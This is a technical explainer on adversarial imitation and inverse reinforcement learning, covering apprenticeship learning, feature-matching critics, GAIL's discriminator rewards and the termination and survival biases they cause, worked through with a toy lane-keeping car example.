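# Adversarial Critics in Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

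## Learning from demonstrations and the role of an adversarial critic

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert performing it. The expert is often a person using a joystick or steering wheel, but it can also be a hand-written controller or an already trained program (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the expert's behaviour directly and methods that try to infer the objective behind it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as the difference between asking "how" the expert does the task and asking "why".

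Adversarial methods add an opponent. While the learner trains, a second player, the critic, searches for whatever still separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner trains to remove the difference. (Reinforcement learning also uses the word for a network that estimates future reward inside "actor-critic" algorithms, which is a different thing.)

### A car in its lane

Suppose a car can be in only two states, the centre of its lane or the edge. A state is everything the driver needs to know to choose what to do next; for a real car, it would include speed, heading and the surrounding traffic. At each time step, the driver has two actions, holding the wheel or turning it. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here every probability is zero or one, because holding leaves the car where it is and turning moves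 it to the other state.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores action $a$ in state $s$. Here it is 1 for each step that begins in the centre and 0 for each step that begins at the edge. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the whole drive, in which a reward that comes $k$ steps after the first is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the car never leaves the centre, the rewards count as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Without discounting, the return of this drive would be infinite if it never ended.

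In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Someone has to write the reward first, which is often the hard part. For example, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) notes that it is easy to list what a good reward for driving should depend on (speed, the position of other cars, the terrain) but difficult to state the exact formula, while recordings of good drivers are plentiful.

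### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest use of such recordings is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action there as the label. When the actions are discrete, the usual loss is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, which falls as the policy gives more probability to the expert's actions. Training requires no interaction with the environment.

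Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a real lane-keeping system. ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a converted Chevy van from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, after about five minutes of training on a human driver's steering. Pomerleau saw that because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. To create such examples, software shifted each image sideways in steps of a quarter of a metre, producing 14 extra images of a misplaced van, and adjusted the steering direction for each. This method works where the right correction can be calculated from geometry, which is possible in few tasks.

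The general name for this problem is covariate shift, meaning that the states a policy reaches in use differ from those in its training data. A small error, perhaps from too few demonstrations or a noisy sensor, takes the learner to a slightly unfamiliar state. It makes worse choices there, which makes another error more likely, and it drifts further from anything the expert recorded.

The toy car shows how much reward this can lose. The expert starts in the centre and always holds the wheel. Suppose a clone fits the data fairly well, so that in the centre it holds nine times in ten and turns one time in ten. The data doesn't cover the edge, so suppose the clone holds there too. It then stays at the edge after its first slip. The chance of still being in the centre is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, on top of the discount, and the expected return is $1/(1-0.9 \times 0.9) = 5.26$ against the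 expert's 10. If the clone instead turned back whenever it reached the edge, its expected return would be 9.17. Most of the loss therefore comes from the clone's behaviour in a state that is absent from the demonstrations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Of Moments and Matching* that, for methods that train only on the expert's states, the lost reward can grow with the square of the task's length.

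### Looking for the reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be best. One attraction is that a reward function can need far fewer entries than a policy, which *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with drivers in a road network. A cloned policy for one destination needs an entry for every road out of every junction, and each new destination needs a new set. With 1,000 junctions and four roads out of each, that makes 4,000 entries for one destination and 4 million if every junction is a destination. A reward function that records drivers' preferences for each road needs 4,000 entries in total, and a route planner can use them to work out the route to any destination.

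Demonstrations do not determine the reward, and rewards that fit them equally well can favour different actions in states they don't cover. Consider three rewards for the toy car: 1 for each step in the centre, a penalty of 1 for each turn of the wheel, and zero for everything. The expert, who starts in the centre and never turns, is optimal under all three. If the car starts at the edge instead, the first reward favours turning back and the second favours staying put, while under the third every action is equally good. The all-zero reward is a standard problem in the field and comes up again in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

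Many rewards can fit the same observed policy, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This rule breaks ties but does not identify the expert's actual reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified, so more data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

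Some of the ambiguity does no harm in the original environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* contains the classic result on which changes to a reward preserve the best policy. One may multiply the reward by a positive number or add a shaping term, which is built from an arbitrary score $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$. At each step, the shaping term adds the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a whole drive, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the score of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may alter which policy is best.

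### Counting visits

The return adds up rewards in order of time. One can instead group them by state and action, asking how often a policy does each thing in each place. The answer is the policy's occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

where $P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ is the probability that a car driven by $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. It is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. For the toy car it looks like this:

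| State and action | Expert's visits | Clone's visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, hold | 10 | 4.737 | 1 |
| Centre, turn | 0 | 0.526 | 1 |
| Edge, hold | 0 | 4.737 | 0 |
| Edge, turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the expected return, multiply each entry by its reward and add up:

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

This is the inner product of the occupancy measure with the reward. It gives 10 for the expert and $4.737 + 0.526 = 5.263$ for the clone, as before. The policy and the environment now affect it only through $\rho_\pi$.

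A table of numbers can be an occupancy measure only if its visits balance. Syed and colleagues use this condition, which requires the visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the visits that lead into it. The clone's visits to the centre meet the condition, since $5.263 = 1 + 0.9 \times 4.737$. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy, so the clone holds the wheel in the centre with probability $4.737/5.263 = 0.9$. This does not work for the expert's policy at the edge, because all the expert's entries there are zero. The gap does not matter in this environment, because a learner with the expert's occupancy measure never reaches the edge, but it would matter in a windier one.

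### The game

The learner does not know the true reward. It can still aim to do about as well as the expert under every reward that might plausibly be the true one, and that aim is a game:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\;\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\;\bigl[\,J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)\,\bigr].$$

The learner chooses a policy $\pi$ from a set $\Pi$, and the critic chooses a reward function $f$ from the reward class $\mathcal{F}$. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$. The expected returns of the expert and the learner under $f$ are $J(\pi_E, f)$ and $J(\pi, f)$. The critic maximizes the gap $J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$, and the learner minimizes this maximum gap. The rewards in $\mathcal{F}$ need a limit on their size, for instance values between −1 and 1, because otherwise the critic could inflate any gap by scaling up $f$.

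Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, gave an early version of this game and argued that planning for the worst case is appropriate when the reward is unknown. Nobody has to write down a reward. The expert's term is estimated by averaging over the demonstrations. The learner's term is an average over the learner's own drives, so a visit to the edge counts against the learner even though the demonstrations contain no such visit.

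In the toy example, a critic free to use any values between −1 and 1 would assign +1 to holding in the centre, which the expert does more often, and −1 to the two things that the clone does more often. The gap is then $5.263 + 0.526 + 4.737 = 10.53$, whereas under the true reward the clone falls short by only 4.74. If the true reward belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, the critic's gap cannot be smaller than the true one, because it is the largest gap in the class.

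That protection depends entirely on the critic's reward class. If rewards can depend on the action but not on the car's position, the best reward function for the critic is +1 for holding and −1 for turning. It gives a gap of 1.05, well below the real loss.

### What a saddle point means

A saddle point of the game is a policy and a reward such that no other reward in the class gives a wider gap for that policy, and no other policy earns more under that reward. Swamy and colleagues show that the gap at this point is zero if the learner can choose the expert's policy and the critic can reverse the sign of any reward. The learner can close every gap by behaving exactly like the expert, and the critic can turn any negative gap positive by reversing the reward's sign.

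The outcome is also the same whichever player moves first. Syed and Schapire take this from von Neumann's minimax theorem. More general versions of the theorem require the sets of policies and rewards to be closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every blend of any two of its members). Neural networks do not in general meet these conditions, so in practice the theorem suggests this result but does not guarantee it.

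A saddle point constrains the policy more than the reward. The critic's final reward only has to make the expert's policy optimal, and a zero reward does that because it makes every policy optimal. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) reduces this problem by adding a bonus for randomness in the learner's policy. With the bonus, the final reward has exactly one best policy, which reinforcement learning on that reward recovers. A zero reward would then produce a driver who turns the wheel half the time, so it no longer explains the expert's behavior.

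### What the adversary may control

The adversary in the game above controls the reward, but an adversary can instead classify behaviour. Ho and Ermon train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a given state and action came from the expert or the learner. The learner gets more reward when the discriminator attributes its behaviour to the expert. The two roles are similar because the discriminator's score is also a function of state and action and can serve as a reward. In training, however, a reward-picking critic maximises a difference in average reward, whereas a discriminator minimises its classification errors.

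An adversary may also leave the reward alone and change the dynamics, usually within an ambiguity set, a collection of transition dynamics that the designer considers possible. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers such sets among its treatments of uncertainty. Suppose that when a car in the centre holds its wheel, a crosswind pushes it to the edge one step in ten. In still air, a policy that always holds earns 10, and so does one that holds in the centre but turns back from the edge. In the wind, the first policy earns 5.26 and the second earns 9.17. A critic that compares the two policies with the expert in still air cannot distinguish them, whatever reward it uses.

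Direct estimation fits a policy or a reward to the recorded demonstrations with no opponent. A game may be preferable because it evaluates the learner on the states that the learner itself reaches and guards against every reward in the class at once. But the learner then needs practice in the environment or a good simulator, and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning as the critic's choice changes. Training may also cycle or collapse instead of converging.

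## Critics that choose a reward from a fixed set of features

The earliest adversarial methods limited the critic to a small class of rewards. A designer lists the features that should matter, such as a car's lane or its distance to the next car, and the critic chooses only how much weight to give each one. Abbeel and Ng (2004) set up the problem this way in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using highway driving as an example, and called it apprenticeship learning.

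Each property is a feature $\phi_i(s,a)$, a number attached to every state and action. With $k$ features and weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$, the reward is $f_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$. Since the return multiplies visits by rewards and adds up, the weights can move outside the sum:

$$J(\pi, f_w) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mu_i(\pi), \qquad \mu_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a).$$

The number $\mu_i(\pi)$ is the discounted total of feature $i$ over a drive, averaged over many drives. The critic's score for a policy depends only on these $k$ feature averages, so two policies that share them earn the same return under every reward in the class, even if they drive very differently.

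### Two limits on the weights

The comparison is easiest to follow in costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let each feature be a cost, and let $d_i = \mu_i(\pi) - \mu_i(\pi_E)$ be how much more of cost $i$ the learner incurs than the expert. The critic chooses weights $w_i$ to maximise $\sum_i w_i d_i$, and its choice depends on which weights are allowed.

Abbeel and Ng's critic may use any weights $w$ whose Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, is at most one. The weighted sum of the excesses $d$ is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as $d$, so the best choice is $w = d/\lVert d\rVert_2$. The gap is then $\lVert d\rVert_2$, the Euclidean distance between the learner's feature averages and the expert's.

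Syed and Schapire's critic may use only non-negative weights that sum to one, so $\sum_i w_i d_i$ is a weighted average of the excesses and cannot exceed the largest one. The critic reaches this maximum by putting all the weight on the largest excess, which gives a gap of $\max_i d_i$, the excess on the learner's worst feature. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) present both critics as cases of one objective in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*.

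Suppose cost 1 is time spent at the edge of the lane and cost 2 is steering effort. The learner incurs 0.6 more of cost 1 than the expert and 0.8 less of cost 2.

| | Abbeel and Ng's critic | Syed and Schapire's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on cost 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Weight on cost 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Gap | $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.0$ | 0.6 |

The first critic penalises both differences. Its weight on cost 2 is negative, so it penalises the learner for steering less than the expert, and a gap of 0.8 would remain if the learner corrected only its drifting. The second critic ignores the learner's lower value on cost 2, so its gap falls to zero once the learner keeps to its lane as well as the expert.

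### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy in rounds. They start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature averages. The critic then looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, the search stops. Otherwise, reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and a new round begins.

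The critic's step is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only the expert. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all earlier policies. After training, the learner picks one of these policies at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the mixture's averages as close as possible to the expert's.

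If the averages agree to within $\epsilon$, the learner's return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under every reward in the class, so the weights need not be the expert's own. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching averages as a practical way around the ambiguity of rewards.

The expert's averages come from recordings, and Abbeel and Ng prove that $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ recorded drives are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 1 on a maximum return of 10, and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000 drives. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, the method worked with far less data. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the method reproduced every style at least roughly. In the "nasty"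 style, the expert was touching another car about 12% of the time and the learner about 13%. The critic's weight on collisions was positive for that style and negative for the "nice" one. However, a person picked the final policy from 30 candidates by inspection, so the test does not show that the automatic blend would have driven as well.

### Raising the weight where the learner does worst

Syed and Schapire's critic starts with equal weights and adjusts them after each round. In the simpler form that Syed and colleagues later gave, and written for costs, the rule is

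$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\beta^{-d_i},$$

after which the critic rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. The constant $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. A cost on which the learner did worse than the expert therefore gains weight, and a cost on which it did better loses weight. In the example above, with $\beta = 0.5$, the two weights go from 0.5 each to $0.5\times 2^{0.6} = 0.758$ and $0.5\times 2^{-0.8} = 0.287$, or 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling. The learner then finds the best policy for the new weights. After the last round, it keeps all the policies it has found and picks one at random for each drive, with equal chances.

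This multiplicative-weights rule suits games that are too large to write out. A 64 by 64 grid with four moves per square has $4^{4096}$ deterministic policies, but each round requires only the best policy for the current weights and that policy's feature averages. The number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's guarantee grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ in Abbeel and Ng's.

### Beating the expert

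Non-negative weights encode the prior knowledge that every listed cost is bad. A policy that incurs less of each cost than the expert is therefore better under every reward in the class. The largest gap the critic can find between the expert's return and the policy's is then negative, because the critic cannot use negative weights to reverse the sign.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a toy highway simulator whose three features were speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied that rate, while Syed and Schapire's reached the same speed with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced those faults exactly, but Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road. Their method produced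 the same figures without an expert, so its improvement on the second expert seems to have come from the signs of the features rather than from the demonstrations.

A designer who is unsure whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can list both the feature and its negative. The critic can then penalise a difference in either direction, so the learner goes back to imitating the expert. In the worked example, this would raise the second critic's gap from 0.6 to 0.8. Choosing the wrong sign is more dangerous than being unsure of it, because the true reward then lies outside the class and the learner may depart from the expert in a direction that lowers the true reward.

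### Solving larger problems

Both methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. Syed and colleagues avoided this for the worst-feature critic by writing the game as one linear program that finds the table of visits with the smallest worst excess, among tables that meet the balance condition described earlier. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the linear program took 80 seconds to come within 5% of the expert's return, and the fastest multiplicative-weights version took 308 seconds.

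The linear program did less well with flawed experts. Syed and colleagues designed three drivers, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learners under randomly drawn true weights. When the learners imitated the driver who only avoided collisions, the linear program's policy scored 7.26 and the multiplicative weights policy scored 8.76, while the driver scored 6.32. No policy can beat an expert on a feature where the expert is optimal, so many policies tie on the worst feature, and the program's objective does not favor the best of them.

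A table of visits is also impractical when a state consists of hundreds of continuous readings. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) keeps the single-problem approach but solves it approximately, with guarantees on the quality of the resulting policy. Ho and colleagues instead train a neural network policy directly. They sample some drives, compute the critic's best weights from the formula above, and, with those weights fixed, adjust the policy slightly to lower its cost. They then repeat this with fresh drives. The method can stop at a local optimum, but on 64-by-64 grids it reached at least 98% of the linear program's performance.

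Ho and colleagues also trained learners to imitate human drivers in a highway simulator, with 610 sensor readings as input. They describe the results as resembling the demonstrations, which overstates the match in places. The learner that imitated an evasive driver averaged 110 km/h, while the human averaged 150 km/h. An older method that had a full model of the simulator matched the human's speed.

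### Rewards as prices

Ho and Ermon showed what these critics have in common. They begin with a problem that has no critic in it: among policies whose occupancy measure equals the expert's for every state and action, find the one with the most randomness, $H(\pi)$. A standard technique for constrained problems, Lagrange duality, replaces each constraint with a price. Let $c(s,a)$ be the price of a visit to state $s$ with action $a$. The problem becomes

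$$\min_\pi\,\max_c\;\Bigl[-H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\bigl(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

With the cost $c$ fixed, minimising over policies is reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. Choosing $c$ is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL is therefore the dual of the problem of matching the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's, and the costs it recovers are the dual variables. The cost should rise where the learner visits more often than the expert and fall where it visits less often.

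So far, nothing limits the prices. Ho and Ermon add a limit by subtracting a convex penalty $\psi(c)$ from the critic's objective. Once the critic has made its best choice, the learner is left to minimise

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c\Bigl[\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \psi(c)\Bigr].$$

The penalty on costs thus fixes the distance that the learner minimises. Take half the sum of squared costs as the penalty. The critic then does best to set each cost equal to the learner's excess visits, and substituting this back leaves half the sum of squared differences in visits. Other penalties lead to other distances:

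| Penalty on the critic's costs | What the learner minimises, apart from the randomness bonus |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing short of an exact match will do |
| Half the sum of squared costs | Half the sum of squared differences in visits |
| Zero for weights of length at most one, infinite otherwise | Euclidean distance between feature averages |
| Zero for non-negative weights that sum to one, infinite otherwise | Excess on the worst single feature |

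The worst excess in the last row can be negative, so it is not strictly a distance. Ho and Ermon's own penalty is derived from a classifier. It allows any negative cost function and adapts to the expert's data.

### How large the class should be

Searching a small class takes little computation, because a formula gives the critic's best weights, but the class can miss large differences in behaviour. In the toy car example, a crosswind pushes the car to the edge one step in ten, and the expert always turns back. The expert's discounted total of wheel turns is 0.83. A learner that turns with probability 0.474 in the centre and never at the edge has the same total. A critic whose features record only the action therefore finds no gap between them, even though the expert's return is 9.17 and the learner's is 1.74.

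Smaller mismatches do limited damage. In Syed and Schapire's guarantee, if the closest reward in the class is wrong by at most $\eta$ in any state, the learner may lose an extra $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.1 per step, the learner can lose 2 points out of 10. This bound doesn't help when the features leave out something essential. In Ho and Ermon's tests of both linear critics on simulated robots, the learners came close to the expert on a one-legged hopper but did worse than random actions on a four-legged walker.

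At the other extreme, the designer can supply one feature for each state-action pair. Syed and colleagues treat the number of features as a measure of how little the designer knows, and in this case the features carry essentially no information about which policies are better. The feature averages are now the occupancy measure itself, and a critic with no limit on its costs requires an exact match. Ho and Ermon object that recordings are finite, so in a large environment most entries in the expert's table will be zero only because no recording included them. On the windy road, for example, about one recording in eight shows the expert staying in the centre for the first 20 steps. If the only recording is one of these, an exact match requires a car that never reaches the edge, which no policy can achieve in that wind. The critic can then make the gap arbitrarily large by raising the cost of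 the edge.

The same trade-off holds when the critic is a neural network. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that agreement on the recorded data carries over to the expert's true behaviour if the reward class is simple enough, but notes that the distance measured with a simple class may be small even when the policies are quite different. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) reaches the same conclusion and also bounds the loss in true return if the true reward is a weighted sum of functions available to the critic.

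That condition is demanding, but assuming that the expert's policy belongs to a small known class can be more so. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-step version of the problem, in which a system learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers. Fitting the examples by maximum likelihood, as behavioural cloning does, has good guarantees if the policy class is small. For mathematics problems, this approach requires modelling how particular students write their solutions, although modelling what makes a solution correct would be enough. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for an expert who always answers correctly, assuming a small reward class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class, and that maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption.

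Their own method is close to Syed and Schapire's. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class and does not depend on how many correct answers a question has. For a reward model with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, the base-2 logarithm is at most $32N$. For tasks with many steps, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) likewise allows an expert whose policy the learner cannot represent, but it still assumes that the true reward belongs to the critic's class.

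## Using a classifier's verdict as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is a compromise between a critic limited to listed features and one that requires an exact match. Its critic is a discriminator, a neural network whose output $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The network doesn't need a list of features, and it tends to give similar scores to similar pairs, so a state missing from the recordings isn't necessarily treated as forbidden.

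Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient back through the image. In imitation learning, the states that follow the learner's actions depend on the environment, whose equations are usually unknown, so the learner cannot follow the gradient from those states back to its actions. GAIL instead turns the discriminator's output into a reward and uses reinforcement learning to train the learner to maximize it.

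### The training loop

GAIL starts with the expert's recordings, a policy network and a discriminator, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and adjust the discriminator to lower its cross-entropy loss. The loss is $-\ln D$ for an expert pair and $-\ln(1-D)$ for a learner pair.
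3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, using the updated discriminator.
4. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to raise its expected return under this reward, then go back to the first step.

Santana uses these labels, as does most current software. The 2016 paper reverses them, so its $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner, and the learner minimises a cost of $\ln D$. Replacing $D$ with $1-D$ turns one version into the other.

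Abbeel and Ng's method solved a whole reinforcement learning problem between critic updates. In GAIL, the policy and the critic each take only a small step per round. Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. The limit matters because the learner estimates its returns from a batch of sampled runs, and a large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin a working policy.

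### What the best discriminator computes

Let $p(s,a)$ be the expert's frequency for a state-action pair and $q(s,a)$ the learner's. These are the two occupancy measures multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that each adds up to one. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl[\,p(s,a)\ln D(s,a) + q(s,a)\ln(1-D(s,a))\,\bigr].$$

A flexible enough discriminator can choose its output for each pair separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, and therefore

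$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+q(s,a)}.$$

If the expert's frequency is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1, the classifier's best output is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. If the learner's frequency rises to 0.3, the best output falls to 0.5.

The same formula gives the density ratio, $D^*/(1-D^*) = p/q$, which is 3 here. Its logarithm, $\ell = \ln(p/q) = 1.10$, is the value the network computes just before its last layer maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A network trained only to sort pairs into two groups therefore estimates the density ratio without estimating $p$ or $q$ separately.

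The formula assumes that the two groups carry equal weight. If the training code pools all pairs and the learner supplies twice as many as the expert, the best output in the example falls from 0.75 to $0.3/(0.3+0.2) = 0.6$. The formula also assumes unlimited data. A discriminator that memorises a few recordings can separate the two groups almost perfectly, which is one source of the instability discussed in a later section.

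### The distance that GAIL minimises

Putting $D^*$ back into the discriminator's objective shows what the learner is up against. Let $m = (p+q)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. The objective becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) - 2\ln 2,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum p\ln(p/m)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two divergences the Jensen–Shannon divergence (many textbooks halve it). It is zero when learner and expert behave identically and reaches its maximum, $2\ln 2 = 1.39$, when they have no state-action pair in common.

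The toy car from the first section gives a value between the two. Dividing the expert's and the clone's visit counts by 10 gives frequencies, and the divergence between them is 0.46. Because the divergence has a finite maximum, a pair missing from the recordings cannot produce the unlimited penalty that made exact matching impractical.

GAIL also fits the previous section's scheme of costs and penalties. The critic's cost is $c = \ln(1-D)$, which is always negative. Ho and Ermon's penalty is the expert's average of $-c-\ln(1-e^c)$, or $-\ln(1-D)-\ln D$ in terms of the discriminator. Subtracting this penalty from the critic's usual objective, $\sum c\,(q-p)$, cancels the expert's $\ln(1-D)$ terms and leaves the classification objective. Their proof covers any convex, strictly decreasing classification loss, and each such loss leads to a corresponding divergence.

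All this assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the policy. The actual algorithm updates the discriminator with only one gradient step per round, so the learner optimizes an approximation to the divergence that is always somewhat out of date.

### From a density ratio to a reward

Only the term $q\ln(1-D)$ in the objective depends on the learner, so GAIL's reward is $-\ln(1-D)$. Researchers have tried several other functions of $D$ that also reward expert-like behaviour. The table gives their values in three situations, the first of which is the example with frequencies 0.3 and 0.1.

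| Reward | Learner visits a third as often as the expert ($D=0.75$) | Equally often ($D=0.5$) | Three times as often ($D=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$, used by GAIL | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| $\ln D$ | −0.29 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)=\ell$, used by AIRL | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| $-\ell e^{\ell}$, used by FAIRL | −3.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| $D$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The reward here for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the subject of the next section, is the log density ratio. Its average over the learner's own behaviour is $-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so maximising it minimises that divergence. FAIRL, a later variant, instead gives the highest reward where the learner already goes somewhat more often than the expert, and its penalty grows very fast where the expert goes far more often than the learner.

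Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use $D$ itself. They train language models and multiply the discriminator's reward by 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and by 0 if it fails. A negative reward would then rank a correct answer below a wrong one, and an unbounded reward could make training erratic, so they wanted a function that is positive and bounded. Using $D$ also corresponds to a known distance, because its average over the learner's behaviour is

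$$\sum\frac{pq}{p+q} = \frac12 - \frac14\sum\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q},$$

which is largest when $p$ and $q$ are equal.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the link between rewards and divergences holds if all episodes (runs of a task from start to finish) have the same length. GAIL's reward shows why. An exact derivation from the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives $-\ln(1-D)-\ln 2$, which is zero when learner and expert match, but the usual version drops the constant. When episodes have a fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But if the learner can end the episode, it also controls how many times the constant is added.

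### When the learner can end the episode

Suppose the toy car can also swerve off the road, which ends the drive, and the discriminator assigns this action $D = 0.01$. The table compares swerving off immediately with driving forever for two drivers, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One driver matches the expert, so $D = 0.5$ at every step. The other is a beginner who gets $D = 0.1$ at every step.

| Reward | Matching the expert for ever | Beginner driving on for ever | Swerving off at once |
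|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 6.93 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| $\ln D$ | −6.93 | −23.03 | −4.61 |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | 0 | −21.97 | −4.60 |

With $\ln D$ as the reward, an agent scores higher by crashing than by imitating perfectly, because every further step adds a negative reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias" and uses "survival bias" for the opposite effect, which comes from an always-positive reward. Termination bias can also arise without a discriminator. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) warns that adding a penalty for each time step to a learned reward teaches an agent to fail quickly wherever failure ends the episode.

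The 2020 paper recommends rewards that can take either sign, such as the log density ratio, and calls them unbiased. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already given a reason to doubt this. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert, so nearly all the learner's rewards are negative and it has an incentive to end the episode. The beginner in the table, for example, loses 21.97 by driving on but only 4.60 by crashing. A reward that can take either sign is therefore unbiased only once the learner is fairly good.

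Survival bias causes problems in tasks that the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate it with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once along the way. The best discriminator gives $D = 1/2$ to the move from 1 to 2, $D = 2/3$ to the move to the goal, and $D = 0$ to the move back, which the expert never makes. GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice and there is no penalty for going back. The direct route has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.73, and most reinforcement learning uses values much closer to 1.

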